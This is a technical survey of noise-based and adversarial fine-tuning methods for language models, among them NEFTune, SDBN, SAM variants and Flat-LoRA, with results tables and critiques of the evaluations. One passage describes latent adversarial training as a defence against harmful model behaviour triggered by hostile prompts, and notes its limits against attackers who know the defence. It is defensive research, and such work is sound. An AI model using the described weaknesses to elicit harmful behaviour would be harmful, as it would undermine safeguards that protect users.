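where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Each $u_{ij}^2$ averages $\tfrac13$, so the noise for the whole text has a length of about $\alpha/\sqrt3$, whatever $L$ and $d$ are. The tokens share this length, and each one moves by about $\alpha/\sqrt{3L}$. With $\alpha=5$, that is 0.29 in a text of 100 tokens and 0.14 in a text of 400. Jain and colleagues borrowed the scaling from work on worst-case perturbations.

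"NEFTune: Noisy Embeddings Improve Instruction Finetuning" tested models with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. After fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, LLaMA-2-7B won 29.8% of the comparisons without noise and 64.7% with it. NEFTune became known for this result, but it is an outlier. On three other datasets, the gain was between 7.5 and 9.3 points. For a compressed 4-bit model fine-tuned on Alpaca for a single epoch, with ChatGPT as the judge, the best setting raised the score from 26.7% to 31.4%.

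The noise made answers longer, and both people and automatic judges tend to prefer longer answers. Jain and colleagues maintain that length alone cannot explain the improvement. They have better evidence that the noise reduced memorization. The model trained with noise had a higher loss on its training data and a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset, and its answers to training prompts shared fewer word sequences with the training answers.

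These results measure answer quality. The AlpacaEval prompts contain no added errors, so a higher win rate is not evidence that the model handles typos better. Scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same, which suggests that the noise changed how the model answered more than it changed the model's knowledge.

### Worst-case noise: FreeLB and SMART

*FreeLB* (2019) introduced a form of adversarial training that perturbs word embeddings to improve generalization rather than security. Adversarial training often makes image classifiers less accurate on clean images, but earlier experiments on language models had shown that it could improve both generalization and robustness.

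The search for a harmful perturbation repeats one uphill step:

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\epsilon\!\left(\delta+\eta\,\frac{\nabla_\delta\,\ell(\theta,e+\delta,y)}{\|\nabla_\delta\,\ell(\theta,e+\delta,y)\|}\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ shortens the result to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer. Standard adversarial training takes several such steps and then updates the weights using only the final $\delta$. But each backward pass that computes the gradient for $\delta$ can also compute the gradient for the weights. FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all the steps and makes one update. The model thus learns from several perturbations of different strength, with no more computation than the standard method.

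SMART, which Jiang, He and colleagues introduced in 2019, penalizes inconsistency instead of error. Let $p_\theta(e)$ be the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers. The main part of the objective is

$$\ell(\theta,e,y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}D\big(p_\theta(e),\,p_\theta(e+\delta)\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two distributions, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the perturbation changes the probabilities from $(0.9,\,0.1)$ to $(0.6,\,0.4)$, the divergence is $0.9\ln1.5+0.1\ln0.25\approx0.23$. The penalty does not use the correct answer $y$, so a model that gives the same wrong answer before and after the perturbation pays nothing. Only the first term rewards being right.

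Li and colleagues compared SMART with R3F, which uses a similar penalty but draws its embedding noise at random, on summarization. They altered articles with typos, deletions, synonyms, and paraphrases, and measured how much the summaries' word overlap with a reference fell. For BART-base, a small summarization model, fine-tuned on news articles, the average drop was 8.1% with R3F and 0.6% with SMART. For Mistral-7B on biomedical articles, the drops were nearly equal, at 13.0% and 12.4%. The BART-base result suggests an advantage for SMART's worst-case noise, but other differences between the methods could contribute to the gap. The Mistral-7B result shows that any such advantage may not carry over to a larger model or another subject.

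### Small Data, Big Noise

Cohen and colleagues studied worst-case embedding noise in parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small part of a model. The most common version, LoRA, freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, so the layer uses $W_0+AB$. BitFit trains only the constants that layers add to their outputs, and Adapter trains small modules inserted between layers.

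After three epochs of ordinary training, each update in their method, SDBN, has four steps:

1. Compute the loss on the clean embeddings and its gradient $g=\nabla_e\ell$.
2. Move every number in the embeddings by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, so that $\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$.
3. Compute the loss at $e+\delta$.
4. Update the trainable weights using this second loss only.

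They argue that random noise is much weaker because so little of it points along the gradient. A sentence of 20 tokens in BERT-base has 15,360 embedding numbers. If the gradient is equally large for all of them, the sign step raises the loss about $\sqrt{15{,}360}\approx124$ times as much as a typical random change of the same size, to first order. But random noise can be larger. NEFTune's noise with $\alpha=5$ is about 230 times longer than the sign step with the chosen $\epsilon$ of 0.0001, and it still penalizes curvature, so experiments are needed to determine which works better.

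One set of experiments used Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 categories. With 1,000 training examples, BERT-base with LoRA classified 66.4% of clean test questions correctly after ordinary training and 72.9% with SDBN. Accuracy depended heavily on the perturbation size. It was 63.0% at $\epsilon=0.001$, worse than with no perturbation, and only 4.4% at $\epsilon=0.01$. Limiting the total length of $\delta$ instead made accuracy less sensitive to the size of the limit, with about 70% at limits of both 0.1 and 1.

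Cohen and colleagues also trained DeBERTa-v3, a newer model of the same kind, on a small part of Banking77. The table shows how many percentage points SDBN added to its accuracy.

| Trained weights | Clean text | Word replaced | Word deleted | Words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | +23.6 | +18.8 | +18.7 | +17.1 |
| BitFit | +16.0 | +11.2 | +12.8 | +11.3 |
| Adapter | +13.3 | +9.4 | +9.8 | +6.2 |
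| All weights | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.8 |

In every row, the gain is largest on clean text, so the absolute gap between clean and altered text widened. The fraction of accuracy lost to the alterations may still have fallen, depending on the starting accuracies. Either way, most of the benefit on altered text seems to come from a better classifier overall. The same pattern appears in SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage. With 500 training examples, DeBERTa-v3 gained 2.8 points on clean text, 2.5 with deleted letters and 2.4 with deleted words.

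When each Banking77 question contained one alteration, such as a deleted or replaced word, training with worst-case noise (SDBN) gave accuracy 3 to 8 points higher on average than either random noise (NEFTune) or ordinary training. These averages leave out each method's best and worst of ten runs. SDBN also took about 1.4 times as long per batch with LoRA, while NEFTune takes almost no extra time, so SDBN used more computation over the same number of epochs.

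Cohen and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning gained so little because a model with all its weights free can overfit the perturbed examples, whereas training few weights focuses the adversarial signal. A simpler possibility is that the small modules gained more because they had not finished learning. BERT-base with LoRA reached only 36.3% when trained on 5% of Banking77, and SDBN added 7 points. With all the data, it reached 91.6%, and SDBN added 0.2. Perturbed examples with a higher loss produce larger gradients, which could speed up slow training. The comparison of gains does not show how much room full fine-tuning had to improve. Training ordinary LoRA for longer, or with a higher learning rate, would help separate the two explanations.

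Cohen and colleagues also explain the gains geometrically, with a two-dimensional plot in which most sentences with an altered word fall inside a region around the clean sentence. Such a plot can make distant points look close. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, the perturbation changes each number in the embeddings by at most that amount, and the embeddings of two different words almost always differ by more. Any gain SDBN brings on altered words is therefore unlikely to come from perturbations large enough to reach them.

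### Perturbing hidden states

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) moves the perturbation deeper into the model. It divides the network into a first part $f_\theta$, which turns text into hidden states, and a second part $h_\theta$, which turns those into an answer. In its general form, latent adversarial training minimizes

$$\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(h_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

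The perturbation applies to the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. The search for the perturbation uses gradient ascent, as in FreeLB. The targeted version needs a harmless and a harmful answer for each prompt. It looks for a $\delta_i$ that makes the harmful answer more probable, then trains the model to give the harmless one despite the perturbation. Separate training on benign examples helps preserve the model's other abilities.

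Researchers perturb hidden states because many different prompts can lead to the same harmful behaviour, and nobody can list them all. If a model behaves well under every hidden-state change up to size $\epsilon$, it also behaves well under any rewording that causes a change of at most that size, including rewordings no attacker has found yet. However, the search for the worst perturbation finds only an approximate worst case, and a rewording may move the hidden states much further than $\epsilon$. Some of the training also goes into states that no text can produce. Perturbing hidden states therefore cannot replace testing with hostile prompts written by attackers who know the defence.

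When Cohen and colleagues added noise to BERT's first, fifth or tenth layer during training on Banking77, accuracy was between 6% and 7%, compared with 57.6% when they added it to the embeddings. They conclude that deeper noise destroys meaning in ways that no real sentence would. But 57.6% is also well below the 66.4% they report for ordinary LoRA with 1,000 examples from the same dataset, so the noise may have been too strong everywhere. A fair comparison would tune the noise level separately for each layer, because hidden states and embeddings can differ greatly in scale.

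### Noise stability

Another approach is to measure how much a model's output depends on noise in the whole input at once. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, define the noise stability of a function $f$ as

$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f)=\mathbb E\big[f(X)f(Y)\big],\qquad Y=\rho X+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,$$

where $X$ and $Z$ are independent standard Gaussian vectors and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between $X$ and its noisy copy $Y$. For $f(x)=x_1$ the stability is $\rho$. For the product of five inputs it is $\rho^5$, because noise in any one of them can change the result. With $\rho=0.5$, these values are 0.5 and 0.03. A stable function thus depends mainly on simple combinations of few inputs.

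An older measure, average sensitivity, changes one input at a time. Haris and colleagues consider it too loose for language models, whose outputs depend heavily on a few tokens. In texts of 256 tokens, they found that only five to ten tokens had a large influence on GPT-2, RoBERTa or Gemma. This would help explain why the random typos tested by Gan and colleagues did much less damage than chosen typos.

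They also turned the measure into a training penalty. It does not add Gaussian noise to embeddings. Instead, it keeps each token with probability $(1+\rho)/2$ and otherwise draws a random one from the vocabulary. If $M(X)$ and $M(Y)$ are the model's output probabilities for the original and altered sequences, training minimizes

$$\ell-\gamma\sum_iM(X)_i\,M(Y)_i.$$

The sum is large when both outputs favour the same answer, and larger still when they do so confidently. Two identical outputs of $(0.9,\,0.1)$ give 0.82, whereas two of $(0.5,\,0.5)$ give only 0.5, although they agree just as well.

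One of the tests was addition modulo 113 with a two-layer transformer. Networks often memorize the training examples of this task long before they suddenly learn the general rule, a pattern known as grokking. The penalty reduced the training needed from about 4,500 steps to 3,300, or 27%. But each step needs an additional forward pass, which takes roughly a third as long as an ordinary training step, and that alone would cancel almost all of the saving. In a test on Wikipedia text, a model reached 70% accuracy in 1,000 steps instead of 4,000, which saves more computation than the extra forward passes add. That model was tiny, with four layers, a vocabulary of 500 tokens and only 1,000 training examples.

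Faster learning does not show that a model is robust. The penalized language model's outputs were more stable than the ordinary model's, but a stable output can still be wrong. In modular addition, replacing a number normally changes the correct answer, so the penalty discourages the model from changing its answer when it should. The penalty speeds up learning anyway, and Haris and colleagues leave the reason open.

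### Training on altered text

A simpler method is to alter the training text itself. Cohen and colleagues tried this after finding that embedding noise hardly helped with typos. Their variant SDBN-h picks one type of edit, such as deleting or swapping letters, and lists every version of the sentence with a single edit of that type. It then chooses the version $z$ with the largest value of

$$g\cdot\big(E(z)-E(x)\big),$$

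where $E$ gives the embeddings and $g$ is the gradient from the clean sentence. The gradient only selects among real misspellings, so every example chosen this way is text that a user could type. The estimate is rough, since a typo can move embeddings too far for a linear approximation. It also requires some way to line up the two texts when the number of tokens changes.

The next table gives percent accuracy on BLESS, a task of classifying the relation between two words, for DeBERTa-v3 trained with LoRA on 1,000 clean examples. SDBN-h applies its typos to part of each batch and embedding noise to the rest.

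| Training method | Clean | Letter deleted | Letters swapped | Letter doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 68.5 |
| NEFTune | 89.1 | 61.2 | 57.2 | 69.4 |
| SDBN | 89.8 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 68.7 |
| SDBN-h | 89.6 | 65.1 | 62.8 | 72.5 |

SDBN-h's advantage of 4 to 6 points over ordinary training is a gain in robustness rather than in general learning, because all four methods do about equally well on clean text. However, the test uses types of typo that also appeared in training. The gains from embedding noise alone are smaller than the variation between runs.

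For tasks where the model writes an answer, Cohen and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to produce several altered versions of each training example, with changes such as typos and paraphrases. This variant, SDBN-p, trains on whichever version currently has the highest loss. They compared it with the embedding methods and with EDA, which edits words at random. They trained LLaMA-3.2-1B for SQuAD and LLaMA-2-7B for TweetQA, which asks questions about tweets, using 200 examples each. Scores are percentages, measuring exact answers on SQuAD and word overlap on TweetQA.

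| Training method | SQuAD, clean | SQuAD, sound-alike words | TweetQA, clean | TweetQA, letters deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.9 | 47.3 | 68.1 | 51.6 |
| NEFTune | 59.7 | 48.1 | 69.3 | 55.1 |
| EDA | 58.9 | 48.0 | 70.0 | 53.1 |
| FreeLB | 57.0 | 44.0 | 76.6 | 60.6 |
| SMART | 52.6 | 40.5 | 66.7 | 49.5 |
| SDBN-p | 59.8 | 52.2 | 80.8 | 65.6 |

FreeLB helped a lot on TweetQA but hurt performance on SQuAD, and SMART hurt performance on both, so neither is a safe default for small generative models. NEFTune and random word edits (EDA) brought similar, mostly small gains. SDBN-p did best throughout, but it used text written by a far stronger model, GPT-5.2. On TweetQA, GPT-5.2 wrote ten new versions of every example in each of 16 epochs, or 32,000 in total, whereas EDA made one altered copy of each example. Some of SDBN-p's 12.7-point gain on clean tweets probably comes from this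 extra text. Training on a randomly chosen version instead of the worst one would show how much the selection adds.

Even a gain from training on altered text can be smaller than it first appears. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small code models (one to seven billion parameters) on about 30,000 programming instructions, either in their original form or altered by typos, synonyms, tense changes and translation into another language and back. They then tested the models on 161 Python problems with clean and altered descriptions. The table shows averages over six models. The first two columns of results give the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, and the last gives the fraction of performance lost when the description was altered.

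| Model | Clean descriptions | Altered descriptions | Relative degradation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.1 | 6.2 | 78.2 |
| Fine-tuned on original text | 30.9 | 26.3 | 12.8 |
| Fine-tuned on altered text | 29.9 | 26.8 | 8.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning brought nearly all of the improvement, without any deliberately altered examples. The models' initial failure on altered descriptions must therefore have had less to do with unfamiliar typos than with something that any instruction training repairs. Training on altered text then raised scores on altered descriptions by only half a point and lowered scores on clean ones by a full point. Based on these averages, about two thirds of the further fall in relative degradation comes from the lower clean score, so the last column alone overstates the benefit.

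The effect also varied between models. On altered descriptions, CodeLlama-7B scored 25.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 29.3% after fine-tuning on altered text, but DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest of the six, fell from 45.2% to 42.4%. Training on typos or on a mixture of all alteration types reduced relative degradation most clearly, whereas training on whole-sentence changes alone had no statistically significant effect. Liu and colleagues found the best balance when 50% to 70% of the training examples were altered.

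## What weight perturbation needs in order to work for transformers and text

In experiments by Cohen, Simai and Shaham, adding noise to the embeddings did little to protect against typing errors. DAMP perturbs the weights instead, and Trinh and colleagues call it domain-agnostic because any network has weights to multiply. The algorithm would run unchanged on a language model, but the argument that it protects against corrupted inputs relies on properties of images and plain feedforward networks, and much of that argument is weaker for text.

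### DAMP's assumptions on text

The derivation starts from the difference $e$ between the corrupted input and the clean one. Photographs can be subtracted pixel by pixel, but for text the difference may be undefined, because a typo can change the number of tokens. If the misspelling "reactviate" splits into "react", "via" and "te", "Please reactivate my card" grows from four tokens to six. Padding the clean text with two empty positions makes subtraction possible, but it pairs "my" with "via" and "card" with "te", so everything after the typo counts as corrupted.

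Theorem 1 limits how far a corruption may move an input. This limit is as loose for padded text as it is for images, since it allows every word to be replaced with an unrelated one.

Swapping one single-token word for another keeps the number of tokens the same but changes the embedding a lot. To imitate the swap, the factor for each embedding entry must equal the new value divided by the old one, so an entry that changes from 0.5 to −0.3 needs a factor of −0.6. For two unrelated words whose embedding entries are independent draws from the same zero-centred Gaussian, half the factors are negative and only about 13% fall between 0.6 and 1.4, the range that DAMP's noise with $\sigma=0.1$ almost never leaves. Even applying DAMP to the embedding table moves an embedding by only about a tenth of its length, while two unrelated embeddings of equal length are about 1.4 lengths apart.

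The argument might hold better in later layers if the model gives a misspelt word nearly the same hidden state as the correct one, but a model that does this already tolerates the misspelling.

The assumption that robustness to simulated disturbances carries over to real corruptions also has less support for text, where embedding noise hardly helped with typos. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) studied six kinds of text perturbation inside language models and found that two perturbations can change the output in similar ways while disrupting different parts of the computation, which is another reason for caution.

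DAMP might still work on text, since a method can work for reasons its theorem doesn't cover. Two arXiv searches, one limited to work since July 2024, found no direct test of this, though one may have been published elsewhere. The closest match was *Beyond Autoregression*, which perturbs language models only after training.

### Noise in attention and normalization

Attention lets a model combine information from different tokens. One set of weights turns the current token's vector into a query, and another turns each available token's vector into a key. The product of a query and a key is a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. A score is noisier than the query or the key because it is the product of two noisy quantities.

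In one dimension, with token values $x$ and $y$, the score is $s=(w_qx)(w_ky)$. If both weights carry independent 10% multiplicative noise, the relative standard deviation of the score is

$$\sqrt{(1+0.1^2)^2-1}\approx0.14.$$

A score of 10 thus typically moves by about 1.4. Suppose a competing token has a score of 9, so that the shares are 73% and 27%. In one dimension, both scores use the same two weights, so if the higher score falls by 1.4 to 8.6, the lower one falls in proportion to 7.7, and the shares change only to 70% and 30%. In a real model, different tokens depend on different weights, so their scores can move separately. If only the higher score falls by 1.4, the shares become 40% and 60%, and the order reverses.

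In wide layers, independent errors partly average out, and this helps most when the contributions to a sum have the same sign. For example, if a score of 10 is the sum of 100 contributions of 0.1, each with independent 14% noise, its standard deviation is only 0.14. If the score is instead the sum of 55 contributions of +1 and 45 of −1, each error is ten times larger and the standard deviation is 1.4.

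Normalization layers rescale a hidden state to a standard size, for example by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries. This turns $(3,\,4)$ into $(0.85,\,1.13)$. Multiplying both entries by 1.1 first doesn't change the result. Multiplying the 3 by 1.1 and the 4 by 0.9 gives $(0.96,\,1.04)$, so normalization cancels a common scaling but not independent noise. Even a common scaling cancels only partly in a transformer, because each layer adds its output to the vector it received. If the added part grows by 10% and the rest doesn't, the proportions change before the next normalization.

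Weight noise can still help transformers despite these complications. DAMP lowered the error of vision transformers, which have both attention and normalization, on corrupted images. It is harder to say whether weight noise also helps with text.

### SAM's early success in fine-tuning

Researchers have tested worst-case weight perturbation on language models more thoroughly than random weight noise. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization*, Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2021) used worst-case perturbation to fine-tune T5, a family of Google models whose input and output are text for every task. To save computation, they used only a quarter of each batch to find the perturbation, which made training about 25% slower instead of doubling its time.

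The table gives their average scores on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. All the test questions were clean, so the results measure accuracy, not robustness.

| T5 size (parameters) | All data, ordinary | All data, SAM | 5% of data, ordinary | 5% of data, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 million | 67.7 | 68.4 | 50.2 | 51.9 |
| 250 million | 75.3 | 78.5 | 52.9 | 56.7 |
| 800 million | 84.3 | 84.6 | 62.8 | 64.3 |
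| 3 billion | 87.2 | 89.1 | 75.9 | 77.0 |

Bahri and colleagues ran each setting once and reported the best checkpoint for each task, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. The gain for the 250-million-parameter model is more convincing because all seven values of $\rho$ they tried scored at least 76.6, against 75.3 without SAM. They also tested separate perturbations for smaller parts of the batch, which had helped Foret and colleagues on images, but found no benefit here.

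### Why SAM can fail in pretraining

SAM does worse when a language model learns from scratch. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on C4, a large collection of web text. Their baseline was AdamW, the usual optimizer for transformers, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of its gradient's typical size. SAM took twice the computation per step and still ended with a slightly higher loss on held-out text. It worked best with the smallest perturbation they tried, which suggests that no perturbation would have been better.

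They explain the failure by splitting the gradient into two factors. The last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p$. Let $r=p-y$ be the output error, where $y$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, and let $J$ contain the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient for one example is $J^\top r$. When SAM moves the weights, both factors change, and to first order

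$$\Delta(J^\top r)\approx \underbrace{J^\top\Delta r}_{\text{logit part}}+\underbrace{(\Delta J)^\top r}_{\text{functional part}}.$$

The functional part describes how the network's function depends on its weights, and it is the part one would hope to flatten. The logit part describes how the loss reacts to the logits, and overconfidence can reduce that curvature. With two possible tokens, the curvature scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives one of them. This factor is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$, whether or not the favoured token is correct.

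Singh and colleagues measured both parts during training. The two soon became comparable in size in vision transformers, but the logit part dominated in language models after the first few steps. The parts also tended to point in opposing directions.

Their remedy, Functional-SAM, takes $J$ at the perturbed weights but $r$ at the original ones:

$$g_{\text{SAM}}=J(\theta+\hat\xi)^\top r(\theta+\hat\xi),\qquad g_{\text{Functional}}=J(\theta+\hat\xi)^\top r(\theta).$$

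The two-weight network used earlier to illustrate SAM shows the difference, though it uses squared-error loss instead of softmax. At $(2,\,1)$ the output is 2, the error $r$ is 1, and the ordinary gradient is $(1,\,2)$. SAM moves the weights to $(2.045,\,1.089)$, where $J=(1.089,\,2.045)$ and the error is 1.23, so its gradient is $(1.34,\,2.51)$. Functional-SAM uses the same $J$ but keeps the error at 1, so its gradient is $(1.09,\,2.05)$. Most of the difference between SAM's gradient and the ordinary one therefore comes from the larger error.

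A further change, preconditioning, scales each weight's perturbation the way AdamW scales its steps. Gradients often point in the directions where the logit part is largest, and preconditioning moves the perturbation away from those directions. The table gives the loss on held-out text (lower is better) when the amount of training text grew with model size. A dash means training became numerically unstable.

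| Parameters (without embeddings) | AdamW | SAM | Preconditioned SAM | Preconditioned Functional-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.9 million | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.63 |
| 42.5 million | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.43 | 3.41 |
| 117.9 million | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.63 | – | – | 2.61 |

The differences are small but larger than the variation between random seeds, which affected the loss only in about the fourth decimal place. In separate fixed-length runs at the largest size, gradually increasing the perturbation eliminated the instability, and SAM then matched AdamW's loss of 3.08. Functional-SAM reached 3.05 without the gradual increase.

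For the smallest model in the table, SAM reduced the largest curvature from 10.6 to 2.7 but still had a higher loss than AdamW. Functional-SAM reduced it only to 6.2 but had the lowest loss. This agrees with the earlier evidence that flatness alone is a poor guide to performance. The account of overconfidence seems incomplete, though. A confidently wrong prediction has low curvature by the measure above, but its error $r$ is large, and SAM's first-order penalty on the gradient's length discourages large errors. The evidence that the logit part does harm is stronger than the evidence for how it does so.

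The comparisons train every method for the same number of steps, so Functional-SAM uses twice as much computation as AdamW. Training longer with AdamW would probably be a better use of the extra computation. For the 118-million-parameter model, AdamW reached a loss of 3.28 in the fixed-length runs and 3.12 in the table's longer runs, which used roughly two to three times as much text. Functional-SAM lowered the loss by only 0.03 in the fixed-length runs. It could still be worthwhile when text is scarcer than computation.

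Data scarcity may also explain why SAM helped T5 but not these models. Fine-tuning goes through a small dataset many times, so a regularizer can reduce overfitting. In these pretraining runs, the model saw each batch once and had little chance to overfit. Singh and colleagues point to another difference, which is that fine-tuning moves the weights only a short distance. SAM may also have a use in pretraining besides lowering the loss. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that a short SAM phase late in pretraining can help a model keep its abilities through later fine-tuning and quantization.

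### From accuracy to robustness

All these language results use clean text. For images, *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether SAM alone protects against adversarial inputs. Its leading example used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and limited the total length of the changes to 32/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
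|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Adam) | 76.0 | 3.4 |
| SAM | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| Adversarial training on the same kind of change | 64.2 | 57.5 |

SAM helps far more under attack than on clean data, so better classification in general can't explain the gain under attack. Zhang and colleagues report the same tendency across several tasks, kinds of data and architectures. However, the attack here was weak, and a ResNet50 trained with SAM had almost no robustness to the one-step attack that Trinh and colleagues used.

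The explanation resembles DAMP's. If a layer computes $Wx$, a change $\delta$ in the input adds $W\delta$ to the result, and a change $\Delta$ in the weights adds $\Delta x$. A network that tolerates changes in its weights might therefore also tolerate changes in its input. Zhang and colleagues work this out for a linear classifier with one reliable feature, which small changes can't flip, and many weak features whose average value is $\eta$ in the direction of the correct label. Adversarial training with input changes of size $\epsilon$ multiplies the relative weight on the reliable feature by $\eta/(\eta-\epsilon)$, which is 2 when $\epsilon$ is half of $\eta$. SAM multiplies it by about $1+\tfrac23\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is now the size of the weight change, which gives 1.007 when $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The theory predicts an effect in the right direction, but it looks too small to explain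 the measured gain.

This reasoning has the same problem on text as DAMP's, because replacing a word makes $\delta$ large and adding a token leaves $\delta$ undefined. Andriushchenko and colleagues also found no relation between flatness and robustness in the BERT models they tested, which is discouraging but doesn't rule out a benefit from training with SAM.

### Scaling and placing the noise

The weight matrices in a transformer differ greatly in scale. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is 5% of the typical size in a matrix whose entries vary by 0.2, but 50% in one whose entries vary by 0.02. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *NoisyTune*, therefore scaled the noise to each matrix $W_i$:

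$$\tilde W_i=W_i+u\cdot\mathrm{std}(W_i),\qquad u\sim\mathrm{Uniform}\!\left(-\tfrac{\lambda}{2},\,\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right),$$

with a separate draw of $u$ for every weight. For the chosen $\lambda=0.15$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 4% of the matrix's own. NoisyTune adds it once, before fine-tuning begins, so it costs almost nothing. It also means that training never averages the loss over different draws, as DAMP does, and so doesn't directly favour flat regions. The idea is to loosen the model's fit to its pretraining data.

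On GLUE, an older collection of language tasks, NoisyTune raised BERT's average score from 79.6 to 80.3 and RoBERTa's from 82.9 to 83.6. Averaged over five runs, it improved the scores of all four models tested on all nine tasks, but these are again scores on clean data. In a separate comparison, using the same size of noise for all matrices made the models worse. This strengthens the suspicion that the additive version of DAMP did poorly on images partly because its noise had the same absolute size everywhere.

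Scaling noise by each matrix's standard deviation, as NoisyTune does, still differs from the multiplicative noise in DAMP. A normalization layer has a learned multiplier, or gain, for each entry of the hidden state. If all the gains in a layer equal 1, their standard deviation is zero, so NoisyTune adds no noise to them, whereas DAMP with $\sigma=0.1$ would change each by about 10%.

Another option is to perturb only some weights. *Make Sharpness-Aware Minimization Stronger* (2022) uses a mask of zeros and ones to choose which weights SAM perturbs. A mask doesn't necessarily save time, because computing it may require the full gradient first. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning*, instead select whole layers before computing any gradient. At each step, their method, SL-SAM, works as follows:

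1. Draw a random set of layers, favouring those whose gradients have recently been large.
2. Compute gradients for these layers only, and perturb their weights.
3. Compute the gradients again and update the same layers, leaving the others fixed.
4. Adjust the probabilities for the next draw.

On large language models, gradient computation involved only 21% of the parameters on average, and Cheng and colleagues report the best fine-tuning scores among the methods they compared. These scores also measure task performance, not robustness to altered text. Training took up to 25.8% less time than with ordinary SAM. The time saved is much smaller than the reduction in parameters because the model still has to run every layer forward, and the gradient has to pass back through fixed layers to reach the active ones.

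SAM-ON, which Zhang and colleagues list among the SAM variants that improve generalization, perturbs only the normalization layers. LLaMA-2-7B has only about 266,000 normalization gains among its nearly 7 billion parameters, so storing the perturbation takes almost no memory. The time saving is smaller, for the same reason as in SL-SAM. If the forward pass, the backward pass for hidden states and the backward pass for weights take equal time, skipping most of the last one when computing the perturbation reduces the time for a SAM step from 2 to about 1.7 times that of an ordinary training step.

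It would also be interesting to apply DAMP's noise to normalization gains. A gain multiplies one entry of the hidden state before that entry reaches the neurons in the next layer, so noise on the gain would be shared across all of them, unlike DAMP's independent factors. This noise still couldn't imitate a change in the number of tokens.

### Perturbation under low-rank fine-tuning

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) saves memory by training only a small correction, $BA$, to each frozen matrix $W$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in $W$. After training, the developer adds $BA$ to $W$, and the model runs as fast as before.

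The obvious way to combine this with SAM is to perturb $A$ and $B$. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Flat-LoRA*, show why that is limiting. Because $B$ starts at zero and stays small, the resulting change to the full matrix is approximately

$$c\,(\nabla_WL)\,A^\top A,$$

where $c$ sets the size. This change responds only to the parts of the input that lie along the rows of $A$, which span at most 8 of 4,096 directions in the example. The finished model could remain sharp in all the others. Corrupted inputs aren't confined to those 8 directions either.

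Applying SAM to the full matrix removes the restriction, but the computer must store a perturbation for every weight. For a model with 7 billion parameters at 16-bit precision, that takes about 14 gigabytes. Flat-LoRA uses random noise on the full matrix instead. For neuron $i$ with $n$ inputs and combined weights $W'_i$, which include the correction, it draws

$$\varepsilon_{ij}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\|W'_i\|^2\right).$$

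Each neuron's noise vector is about $\sigma$ times as long as its weight vector, however many inputs the neuron has. For weights $(3,\,4)$ and $\sigma=0.05$, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.18, whereas 5% multiplicative noise would have standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.20. Training updates only $A$ and $B$ using the noisy weights, and $\sigma$ increases gradually. The computer needs to store only a random seed and one length per neuron, from which it can recreate the noise.

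On LLaMA-2-7B, Flat-LoRA raised accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 57.5% to 60.7%, well beyond the variation between runs. Memory use rose from 23.49 to 23.61 gigabytes and training time from 7 hours 22 minutes to 7 hours 33 minutes. On two small tasks with T5, Flat-LoRA did about as well as SAM on the full matrix and took half the time, though the differences in scores were within the variation between runs. On LLaMA-2-13B trained on Alpaca instructions, it raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 51.2% to 51.9%. Li and colleagues describe this as a test outside the training domain, but the questions were undamaged, so it measures transfer to other tasks.

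Flat-LoRA improved robustness to image corruption. CLIP, a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, gained 1.4 points from Flat-LoRA at the mildest level of corruption and 3.6 points at the most severe. The gain on clean images was about one point, so some of the benefit was specific to corrupted images.

The table compares the costs. For SL-SAM, the relative time assumes that ordinary SAM takes exactly twice as long as training without it.

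| Method | Extra memory during training | Relative training time | Measured on language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
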